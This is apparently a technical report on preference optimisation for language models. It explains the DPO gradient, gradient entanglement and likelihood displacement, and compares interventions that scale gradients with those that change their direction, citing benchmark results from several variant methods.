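# Gradient-norm scaling and directional interventions in preference optimisation

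## How a preference pair changes a language model

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, and human raters or, often, another model label the better one *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*. The prompt and its two labelled responses form a *preference pair*. Developers then adjust the model so that the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

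Each preference pair changes the model's parameters slightly. The change has a size and a direction, and researchers have tried to improve both. *Gradient-norm scaling* makes the change larger or smaller but keeps its direction. A *directional intervention* alters the direction, for instance by weakening the part of the change that comes from the rejected response. Both are useful because some training failures come from steps of the wrong size and others from steps in the wrong direction. The distinction is easiest to follow in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), because its mathematics is short and explicit.

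Before DPO, the dominant method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to the human labels. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss on the pairs themselves. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this makes the procedure resemble supervised learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts the earlier SLiC-HF as the first modern method of this direct kind, though it did not catch on. DPO spread after a short delay, while practitioners found out that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.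 Zephyr-β, in October 2023, began a run of well-known models trained with DPO or its variants, including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were still building preference data for direct methods in 2025.

### The log-probability of a response

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Since a product of hundreds of fractions is awkward to handle, researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

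log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and y_t is its t-th token. The *policy* π_θ is the model in training, and θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09, and its log-probability is about −2.41. A log-probability is never above zero, and each decrease of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7. A long response has a very low log-probability even when every token is likely. For example, 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each give about −44.6.

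### Gradients as arrows

The gradient of a log-probability is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability changes when that one parameter moves slightly. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use the names *chosen gradient* and *rejected gradient* for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. With w for winner and l for loser, these are

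s_w = ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) and s_l = ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x).

Because a log-probability is a sum over tokens, its gradient is also a sum, with one vector for each token.

The *norm* of a vector, ‖s‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its *direction* is the vector divided by its norm, s/‖s‖. The *inner product* of two vectors, ⟨a, b⟩, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and their *cosine* is the inner product divided by both norms, ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its norm but not its cosine with any other vector.

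Suppose a model has two parameters, with s_w = (2, 1) and s_l = (3, 0). The norms are about 2.24 and 3, the inner product is 2·3 + 1·0 = 6, and the cosine is about 0.89. The two vectors point in similar directions, so a parameter change that raises one log-probability tends to raise the other.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

The loss starts from the objective of RLHF, which is to make the expected reward r(x, y) as large as possible minus β times the KL divergence from the *reference model*. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the policy itself generates, and β sets the price of drift. For any given reward, the best policy under this objective has an exact form:

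π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The factor Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). They then put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. In that model, a rater prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel, which is fortunate, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and very expensive to estimate. With the trainable policy in place of π*, the negative logarithm of the preference probability is the DPO loss for one pair:

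L = −log σ(βm)

m = [log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

The quantity m is the *margin*. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair begins at m = 0 with a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and the loss falls as m grows. A positive margin means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The rejected response can still be the more likely of the two.

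The gradient takes three lines, which follow Lambert's derivation. The chain rule gives

∇L = −[σ′(βm)/σ(βm)] · β∇m

The logistic function satisfies σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) and 1 − σ(u) = σ(−u), so

∇L = −β σ(−βm) ∇m

The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to ∇m, which leaves

∇L = −β σ(−βm) (s_w − s_l)

The result has three factors. One is the coefficient β, a constant that the developer chooses. It appears both in front and inside the logistic function, so it partly controls the step size as well as keeping the model close to the reference model.

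The second factor, σ(−βm), is the *logistic weight*. It lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.5 for a pair with margin 0, 0.27 at margin 10, and below 0.01 at margin 50. At margin −10, where the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is lower under the policy than under the reference model, the weight is 0.73. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that its implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), still ranks wrongly.

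The last factor is the difference s_w − s_l. Since β and the logistic weight are positive numbers, this difference alone determines the direction of a single pair's gradient.

### What one small step does

Plain gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. With learning rate η, the step is Δθ = −η∇L = C(s_w − s_l), where C = ηβσ(−βm). To find out what the step does to a response, Yuan and colleagues use the *first-order approximation*:

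Δ log π_θ(y | x) ≈ ⟨∇ log π_θ(y | x), Δθ⟩

In words, a small step changes a log-probability by the inner product of the step with that log-probability's gradient. The approximation treats the log-probability as a straight slope over the length of the step. Applied to the two responses of the pair, it gives

Δ log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ C(‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩)

Δ log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ C(⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the change in the margin, C‖s_w − s_l‖², which cannot be negative. To first order, then, a DPO step on a pair never reduces that pair's margin, but it can make the chosen response less likely or the rejected one more likely. In the two-parameter example, ‖s_w‖² is 5, ‖s_l‖² is 9 and the inner product is 6, so the chosen log-probability changes by −C and the rejected one by −3C. The margin grows by 2C and the loss falls, even though the chosen response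 becomes less likely. This happens because both changes depend on the inner product, a dependence that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

The guarantee that the margin widens also applies only to log-probabilities. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same step for plain probabilities, where each change is multiplied by the response's current probability. If the chosen response in the example starts at 0.3 and the rejected one at 0.01, their probabilities change by −0.3C and −0.03C, so the gap between them narrows while the margin widens.

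The approximation is a good guide to what a single step tends to do, but is less reliable for predicting the result of a long run. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, put its error at the order of η², so halving the learning rate cuts the error of a single step to about a quarter. Real training takes many steps, and s_w and s_l change during it. In a small sentiment task with GPT-2, Yuan and colleagues saw the chosen log-probability fall in cases where their first-order condition predicted a rise, and they suspect that the approximation was too loose there.

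The step can also change the probabilities of responses that are in neither half of the pair, although the loss contains no term for them. For example, a softmax over three scores, which are the only parameters, might give three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The gradient of the rarest token's log-probability is (−0.90, −0.09, 0.99), so a step of size 1 against it raises the scores of the other two tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The probabilities become about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The rarest token could lose at most 0.01, so most of the leading token's gain came from the middle token, which the step did not target.

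### Four training failures

The failures below can occur together in one run, and a widening margin rules out none of them.

*Stalled training* is the loss of a useful gradient before the model has improved enough. DPO's logistic weight can cause it. Ren and Sutherland point out that pairs the policy already separates well produce little further update, even if the margin is wide only because the rejected response has become less likely and the chosen response has become no more likely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) call this fading signal loss saturation in *Gradient-Gated DPO*.

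*Excessive drift* occurs when the policy's output distribution moves too far from the reference model's. Drift is usually measured by KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that limiting drift in RLHF keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in its outputs. DPO has no separate reward model, but its preference pairs still cover only a small part of what the policy can generate.

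*Likelihood displacement* is a fall in the log-probability of chosen responses while training lowers the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Unintentional Unalignment* and defined it both for a single pair and for the average over a dataset. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example opposite in meaning.

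The *squeezing effect* is the movement of probability to outputs that the model already favoured, as in the three-token example. Ren and Sutherland, who named it, prove for a single softmax prediction that the penalised token loses probability and the most likely remaining token gains probability. Less likely tokens only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is peaked and the penalised token is rare. The mechanism is not specific to DPO, and *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning.

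## What separates scaling a gradient from changing its direction

Suppose a training method would make an update g on some data, and would make an update g′ on the same data after a developer modifies the method. The modification is gradient-norm scaling if g′ = ag for some number a > 0, and a directional intervention otherwise. If neither vector is zero, the cosine between g and g′ is exactly 1 under scaling and less than 1 under a directional intervention. A modification that doubles the update's length and turns it by ten degrees is therefore directional.

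The factor has to be positive because a negative one reverses the gradient's direction, which can happen in ordinary training. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a target margin λ. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* that IPO multiplies s_w − s_l by 2(λ − m), where m is the pair's current margin. Once m exceeds λ, the factor turns negative and the next step narrows the margin. DPO's factor, βσ(−βm), shrinks towards zero as m grows but stays positive.

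For a single pair, DPO's logistic weight only scales the gradient. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) labels s_w − s_l the "direction term" of the DPO gradient. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) illustrates this with a log-linear model, in which the policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(v·φ(x, y)) and then normalises. The features φ(x, y) of each response are fixed, and training adjusts only the vector v. The difference s_w − s_l is then a constant, δ = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l), so training on one pair moves v along a straight line. The logistic weight, which starts at 1/2, affects only how fast v moves.

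In a neural network, s_w and s_l both change after every step, so the path curves. Two runs that differ only by a scaling factor will reach different parameters and compute different gradients there. The definitions above therefore apply to one update at a time.

### Why a pair weight cannot reverse a fall

To first order, a DPO step changes the chosen log-probability by C(‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩) and the rejected one by C(⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²), where C is the product of the learning rate, β and the logistic weight, all of them positive. A *pair weight*, a positive number that multiplies the pair's whole gradient, adds a fourth factor to C. None of these factors can change the sign of either bracket. If the first bracket is negative, the chosen response becomes less likely at every positive value of C. Scaling can prevent this only by setting C to zero, in which case the model learns nothing from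 the pair.

The signs depend on how the inner product compares with the two squared norms. Yuan and colleagues distinguish three cases in their October 2024 analysis of gradient entanglement.

| Inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖s_w‖² and ‖s_l‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖s_w‖², below ‖s_l‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above ‖s_l‖², below ‖s_w‖² | Rises further | Rises |

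A fourth case, in which the chosen response's probability falls and the rejected one's rises, cannot occur. It would require the inner product of s_w and s_l to exceed both ‖s_w‖² and ‖s_l‖², but the inner product is at most ‖s_w‖ ‖s_l‖, which always lies between the two squares.

The chosen response rises if the cosine between the two gradients is below ‖s_w‖/‖s_l‖, and the rejected response falls if the cosine is below ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖. One of these ratios is always at least 1, so at most one condition can fail, the one for the response with the shorter gradient. If the gradients have equal length, neither response moves the wrong way, however similar the gradients are. The chosen response therefore falls only if the rejected gradient is longer and the cosine is high enough. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer, which would explain why both responses fall together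 more often than they rise together.

"Longer" here refers to gradients with respect to the model's parameters. *AdaDPO* (2026) describes a different imbalance, in the slope of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. If the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the slope is five times steeper for the rejected response, because the derivative of log p is 1/p. The paper correctly treats this imbalance as distinct from likelihood displacement, because the ratio of 5 does not determine which of s_w and s_l is longer.

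### A worked example

Let ‖s_w‖ = 1, ‖s_l‖ = 2 and the cosine be 0.8, so that the inner product is 1 · 2 · 0.8 = 1.6. With C = 0.01, the changes are

chosen: 0.01 · (1 − 1.6) = −0.006

rejected: 0.01 · (1.6 − 4) = −0.024

margin: −0.006 − (−0.024) = +0.018

The chosen response becomes about 0.6% less likely and the rejected one about 2.4% less likely.

If a developer halves C, by whatever means, each number halves:

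| | C = 0.01 | C = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | −0.006 | −0.003 |
| Rejected log-probability | −0.024 | −0.012 |
| Margin | +0.018 | +0.009 |

The smaller step changes both the margin and the chosen response's log-probability by half as much. Two such steps raise the margin by the same 0.018 and lower that log-probability by the same 0.006. At either step size, the chosen response loses one third of a unit of log-probability for each unit of margin gained.

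For the chosen response to rise, one of the quantities inside the bracket has to change. The cosine could fall below 1/2, the ratio of the two norms. Alternatively, a developer could use side weights to halve only the rejected gradient. The chosen response would then gain 0.002, the rejected one would lose 0.004, and the update would turn by 45°.

### The first experiments

Yuan and colleagues looked for the effect in two settings. In the realistic one, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of posts with pairs of compared summaries. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained for one epoch with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the effective batch size was 16 pairs and β was 0.1.

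Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell on the evaluation data, and the rejected one fell further, as in the middle row of the table of cases. Four other losses (CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF) add a term that rewards the chosen response's own likelihood, and the chosen log-probability rose under all four. Under every loss tested, the chosen and rejected curves moved up and down together from step to step.

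These runs agree with the analysis but test it only loosely, because the curves average over many pairs while the theory applies to each pair at each step. The comparison between losses is stronger evidence because the extra term helped the chosen response, as the analysis implies it should.

The other setting was small enough to isolate a cause. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements such as "1 week to my Birthday!", then applied DPO with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. They varied only the wording around the label. The table shows the chosen response for a positive statement; the rejected one has "negative" in place of "positive".

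| Format | Chosen response | Chosen log-probability under DPO | Cosine of s_w and s_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | Rose | Fell quickly and stayed negative |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | Fell | Positive |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | Fell further | Positive and higher |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | Fell | Measured token by token |

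In the last format, the researchers compared the gradients of each token in one response with those of each token in the other. The cosine between "positive" and "negative" was below zero. The cosines for the words that both responses share were much higher, some of them close to 1. The uninformative words therefore kept the gradients of the two responses similar, despite the difference at the one informative word.

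The experiment supports the link between shared wording, a higher cosine and a larger fall. It does not confirm the exact threshold, because the chosen response fell in the two suffix formats, contrary to the first-order prediction.

### Why shared tokens raise the inner product

The single-token format is the easiest to explain. Suppose that only the model's last layer is trainable and that the model spreads its probability evenly over M candidate tokens, including the two labels. Yuan and colleagues prove that the two gradients then have the same length and an inner product of −‖h‖²/M, where h is the model's internal representation of the prompt. Dividing the inner product by the squared norm, ‖h‖²(M − 1)/M, gives a cosine of −1/(M − 1), which is −1 with two candidates and about −0.11 with ten. Raising one token's probability lowers the others', so the two gradients oppose each other and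 DPO works as its designers intended.

Shared tokens after the point of difference have the opposite effect. Both responses contain the same token in almost the same context, so the parameter change that makes it more likely in one also makes it more likely in the other. DPO adds one of these gradients and subtracts the other, and what remains depends on which gradient has the larger norm.

A two-token vocabulary is enough to show this. Suppose the shared token has probability 0.9 after the chosen prefix and 0.8 after the rejected one. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores has the entry 1 − p for that token and −p_j for every other token j, so the chosen gradient is (0.1, −0.1) and the rejected gradient is (0.2, −0.2). They point in the same direction (cosine 1), but the rejected gradient is twice as long. If both prefixes share the same two scores as parameters,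 the step is C times the difference between the chosen and rejected gradients, which is C(−0.1, 0.1). The shared token is equally right in both responses, but this step lowers its log-probability by 0.02C in the chosen response and 0.04C in the rejected one.

Yuan and colleagues prove the general version for two responses of equal length that differ in one token. They treat the model's scores at each position as the trainable parameters. To first order, the log-probabilities of the chosen response's tokens before the difference do not change, the differing token gains log-probability, and no shared token after it gains any. The change in the chosen response's total log-probability therefore gets worse as the shared ending gets longer. The proof assumes that each shared token is at least as likely after the chosen beginning as after the rejected one, and that every alternative token is at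 most as likely. In the two-token example, swapping the probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 makes the chosen gradient longer than the rejected one, and the shared token then becomes more likely in both responses.

The same arithmetic suggests why the rejected gradient is so often the longer one. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the absolute values of the entries in a token's gradient with respect to the scores add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.99 has a gradient of size 0.02, and a token with probability 0.5 has one of size 1. Unlikely tokens therefore tend to produce long gradients. Since DPO makes rejected responses less likely, their gradients would tend to lengthen during training. This is only a tendency, because backpropagation from the scores to the parameters also affects the length.

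Shared tokens *before* the difference have identical contexts, so they contribute the same vector, A, to both gradients. A cancels in s_w − s_l and does not affect the direction of the step. It still raises the inner product, and the step can still change the prefix tokens' probabilities if their parameters overlap with those of the differing token. In the last-layer model above, with a difference only at the final token, the chosen log-probability changes by C(‖h‖² + ⟨A, b_w − b_l⟩), where b_w and b_l are the gradients of the two final tokens and h is now the representation from which the model predicts them. A long prefix can make the second term negative enough to outweigh the first.

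### Measurements on newer models

Chen and colleagues tracked the cosine during training on Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, under DPO and a range of other losses. They describe it as typically positive and below 1. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities fell together for long stretches on both Pythia models. The effect was milder on Qwen2.5, where the chosen log-probability declined gradually. Like Yuan and colleagues, they plot the cosine but do not tabulate it, so these studies are better evidence for its usual sign than for any typical value.

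In one of their comparisons, CPO produced a low cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients, which makes it easier for the chosen response's likelihood to rise while the rejected one's falls. But in several runs both rose, because the extra likelihood term weighted the chosen gradient too heavily. Predicting the outcome therefore requires the norms and weights of the two gradients as well as their cosine.

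Many more studies have recorded the joint fall without measuring gradients. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works for DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero, and Mouiche and Bahi plot it for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. These reports leave little serious doubt that the fall happens, but they are weaker evidence for the mechanism, since a fall over thousands of steps can also come from interactions that the analysis of a single pair leaves out.

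### When the premises fail

The sign argument assumes one pair, a small step and plain gradient descent. Real training usually violates all three assumptions.

Scaling pairs' gradients by different amounts can change the direction of a batch update, because the update is the weighted sum of those gradients. Suppose two pairs have perpendicular gradients of equal length. With equal weights, the sum points at 45° to the first gradient. With weights of 3:1, it points at about 18°, since the tangent of the angle is 1/3. The update has turned by about 27°, although each pair's gradient has kept its direction.

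This change in direction can make a chosen response's log-probability rise instead of fall. Suppose that a pair's own gradient lowers its chosen log-probability by 0.006 and that another pair in the batch raises it by 0.004. The net change is −0.002, but doubling the second pair's weight makes it +0.002. The sign argument still holds for each pair's own contribution, but the contributions of other pairs can outweigh it. This may also have affected the GPT-2 experiment, where the dataset contained only two response strings per format, and they swapped chosen and rejected roles between positive and negative statements.

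For larger steps, the change in the chosen log-probability is not linear in the step size. In the log-linear model, as v moves along δ, the slope of the chosen log-probability is φ(x, y_w)·δ minus the policy's average of φ(x, y)·δ over all responses. Moving along δ shifts probability to responses with a high φ(x, y)·δ, so this average never decreases and the slope never increases. The chosen response's probability may therefore rise at first, but once it starts to fall, it keeps falling as the step grows.

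Scaling helps when the chosen response's probability would rise after a short step but fall after a long one, because a smaller step or an earlier stop keeps the gain. If the probability falls from the outset, no step length will help in the log-linear model. Neural networks do not have to follow that model, but some training runs show a similar rise and fall. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that under DPO the chosen response's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined steadily. It ended at about +2, while the rejected response's ended at −25. Because the chosen response's reward was still positive, that response remained more likely than under the reference model.

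Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient by its own running average, so its step, unlike that of plain gradient descent, departs from the gradient's direction even without any intervention. For any optimiser's step Δθ, the first-order change in the chosen log-probability is ⟨s_w, Δθ⟩. Multiplying Δθ by a positive number preserves the sign of this change, but multiplying the gradient before it enters the optimiser can change it.

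### Sorting the interventions

A modification can scale one pair's gradient and also change the direction of the batch update, so the table below has a column for each effect. Its entries follow from the definitions and assume plain gradient descent.

| Intervention | What it changes | Effect on one pair's gradient | Effect on the batch update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient β | The common factor and the logistic weight | Scales it | Scales it at the first step, turns it once margins differ |
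| Global clipping | The whole batch gradient, by one factor, when its norm exceeds a limit | Scales it | Scales it |
| Pair weights | Each pair's gradient, by its own factor | Scales it | Turns it, unless the weights are equal or the gradients parallel |
| Length normalisation | The chosen and the rejected gradient, each divided by its response's length | Turns it, unless the lengths are equal | Usually turns it |
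| Added chosen-likelihood term | An extra multiple of s_w | Turns it | Turns it |
| Token masks | Single token terms inside s_w or s_l | Turns it | Turns it |
| Per-layer factors | Each layer's entries, by that layer's factor | Turns it, unless the factors are equal | Turns it, unless the factors are equal |
| Projection | The component along a given direction, which it removes | Turns it, unless that component is zero | Turns it, unless that component is zero |
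| New data | s_w and s_l themselves | Replaces it | Turns it |

The table leaves out special cases where a change that normally alters the gradient's direction only scales it. For example, adding a chosen-likelihood term would leave the direction unchanged only if s_w and s_l lay on the same line.

Although developers usually treat β as a single setting for the whole run, it can change the direction of a batch update as well as its size. At the first step, all pairs have the same logistic weight, so β only scales the update. Once margins differ, β also sets how sharply DPO favours pairs with small margins. For two pairs with margins 0 and 10, the logistic weights are 0.5 and 0.27 at β = 0.1, but 0.5 and 0.007 at β = 0.5. If the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the batch update lies 28° from the first pair's gradient at β = 0.1 and less than 1° from it at β = 0.5.

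Global clipping is the closest to pure scaling of the methods in the table, but only within a single step. Over a run, it shrinks the largest batch gradients and leaves the others unchanged, so it changes how much each batch contributes to the final model. If a developer clips each pair's gradient separately, the clipping weights the pairs differently and changes the direction of the batch update.

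SimPO and R-DPO both correct for length, but only SimPO changes the direction of a preference pair's gradient. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the chosen gradient gets half the factor of the rejected one, which changes the direction of the pair's update. R-DPO puts the difference in length inside the logistic function. Chen and colleagues show that the chosen and rejected gradients then keep equal factors, so R-DPO only scales the pair's gradient and cannot change the sign of either response's first-order change.

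Chen and colleagues use "direction" differently from this report. They write the update of every loss they study as d_w s_w − d_l s_l and conclude that the losses share the same update directions and differ only in the scalars d_w and d_l. This is true of s_w and s_l separately, but the model moves along their weighted difference, which changes direction whenever the ratio d_w/d_l changes (again unless s_w and s_l lie on one line). By this report's definition, most of the losses they compare are directional interventions relative to DPO.

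A method can change the gradient's direction even when its two factors are equal. TI-DPO, which weights tokens by their estimated importance, has d_w = d_l in the derivation, as DPO does, but its weights are inside the sums over tokens and so change s_w and s_l themselves. *GAW-PO* changes only s_l. It leaves the chosen tokens at full weight and weakens the penalty on the rejected tokens whose gradients align most with the chosen response.

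## Giving some preference pairs more weight than others

DPO already weights preference pairs unequally through the logistic weight σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5 for every pair. The weight can at most double, when a pair's margin m becomes very negative, but it can shrink almost to zero as the margin grows. DPO therefore changes the relative weights of pairs mainly by reducing the weight of those with large positive margins.

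The margin is relative to the reference model, so a pair can have a wide margin even when the policy ranks it incorrectly. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response in a pair has a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one under the reference model. If training raises the margin to 15, the rejected response is still ahead by 5 under the policy, but the logistic weight has dropped to 0.18. A pair that the reference model already ranked correctly by 20, and whose margin has reached only 2, has a higher weight, 0.45.

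### The argument for favouring misranked pairs

In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) base a method on this mismatch. They treat ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, as the main determinant of how well preference training works. But the earlier work they cite found that ranking accuracy predicts the quality of a model's answers only within a certain range of KL divergence.

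They then write DPO and its relatives as −log σ(r − γ), where r is the policy's own score difference between the two responses, without the reference model, and γ is an offset. They call γ a margin, but it is not the same as m. The pair's weight is σ(γ − r), so for a given r the weight depends only on γ. This step is safe because it is algebra.

The next premise is that gradient from correctly ranked pairs is wasted, while misranked pairs need a large weight. This is easier to dispute, because a pair counts as correct as soon as r passes zero, and a policy that only just ranks it correctly in training may fail on a similar prompt. Increasing a small positive r may therefore be useful.

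Finally, Deng and colleagues claim that existing offsets do not depend on how well the policy currently ranks each pair. DPO's offset is β times the reference model's log-probability gap, which stays fixed during training and can have either sign. DPO can therefore give a misranked pair a small weight and a correctly ranked one a large weight, as in the example above. SimPO's offset is a positive constant, so a misranked pair always has a weight above 0.5, but a correctly ranked pair can also have a large weight. The claim is right that such weightings are possible, but the algebra does not show how often they occur.

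AMaPO's own offset depends on how a pair compares with the rest of its batch:

r = β [log π_θ(y_w | x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l | x)/|y_l|]

γ = max(0, μ(μ − r)/sd)

h = βe^γ if γ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The lengths |y_w| and |y_l| are in tokens, and μ and sd are the mean and standard deviation of r in the batch. The loss is −log σ(r − h), with h held constant during differentiation, so each pair's weight is σ(h − r). The length normalisation, which comes from SimPO, changes the direction of each pair's gradient relative to DPO's, while the adaptive offset only scales the gradient.

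With β = 3, roughly the best value in the paper's tests, and μ = sd = 1, a pair at r = 1.01 has no offset and a weight of 0.27, while a pair at r = 0.99 has an offset of 3.03 and a weight of 0.88. The weight therefore jumps at the batch mean, and the pair at 0.99 gains weight even though the policy ranks it correctly. Misranked pairs gain less than the argument implies, because their weight is already at least 0.5 without an offset, so an offset can at most double it. The formula also relies on a positive batch mean. If μ were negative, pairs above the mean would receive the offset instead.

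Deng and colleagues tested AMaPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They applied supervised fine-tuning to the base models, then trained them on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For the instruction-tuned models, each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model called PairRM picked the best and the worst. The extended version, *AMaPO* (2025), specifies one epoch with Adam and a batch size of 128. The table gives length-corrected win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automatic judge. α-DPO is another method whose offset varies by pair.

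| Method | Llama base | Llama Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 44.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| α-DPO | 21.7 | 46.6 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| AMaPO | 26.4 | 46.1 | 24.3 | 34.5 |

SLiC, IPO, KTO and CPO all scored below SimPO. On RM-Bench, which tests ranking accuracy directly, AMaPO beat SimPO by an average of only 0.6 to 1.7 points. None of the four methods in the table correctly ranked more than 26% of the pairs in which the better answer had the worse style.

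The ablations give mixed support to the premise that gradient on well-ranked pairs is wasted. On base Llama, removing any component of AMaPO lowered the win rate, by 1.5 to 5.6 points. On Llama Instruct, removing the zero offset for well-ranked pairs raised it from 46.1% to 48.6%, and a variant without the adaptive scaling reached 47.2%. But on MT-Bench, another benchmark with an automatic judge, these two variants scored 6.7 and 7.0, below the full method's 7.2. Whether neglecting well-ranked pairs helps seems to depend on the starting model, its data and the benchmark.

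### Weights from the reward gap and from the prompt

Some methods instead give badly misranked pairs less weight. FocalPO, which *AMaPO* describes in its appendix, multiplies DPO's loss by a power of σ(βm), the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the label.

An older example came out of an attempt to adapt β to the data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, reasoned that a pair with a wide reward gap contains little information and invites overfitting, so it calls for a larger β and a more cautious update. Their per-pair coefficient is

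β_i = [1 + α(M_i − M_0)]β_0

where M_i = β_0m_i is the pair's implicit reward gap, M_0 is a running average of such gaps, and α lies between 0 and 1. If β_i counts as a constant during differentiation, the factor on the pair's gradient is β_iσ(−β_im_i). For β_0 = 0.1, α = 0.5 and M_0 = 0, it compares with DPO's factor as follows.

| Margin m | −10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
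| Per-pair β | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.0001 |

Pairs at both extremes lose weight. The coefficient reaches zero at m = −20 and would turn negative below that, reversing the pair's gradient, so the formula needs a floor.

The per-pair version did worse than DPO when Wu and colleagues mixed ordinary pairs from Anthropic-HH with easier ones, for which a small fine-tuned model had written the rejected response. With 40% easy pairs, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answer to the dataset's chosen one in 29.2% of comparisons, and the per-pair model's answer in 16.8%. The figure was 34.9% with a single β for each batch, computed from the batch's average gap. Wu and colleagues explain that per-pair coefficients magnify the influence of outliers.

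The final method uses the batch-level β and drops a fifth of each batch, mostly outliers. On Anthropic-HH, it raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2% for Pythia-410M, from 42.8% to 48.7% for Pythia-1.4B and from 51.5% to 57.1% for Pythia-2.8B. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Since all pairs in a batch share one β, these gains are weak evidence for or against weighting pairs individually.

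In September 2026, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed weights that depend on the strength of the preference and on the prompt. The main version of their loss is

L = −log σ([β_0m − τk]/q(x))

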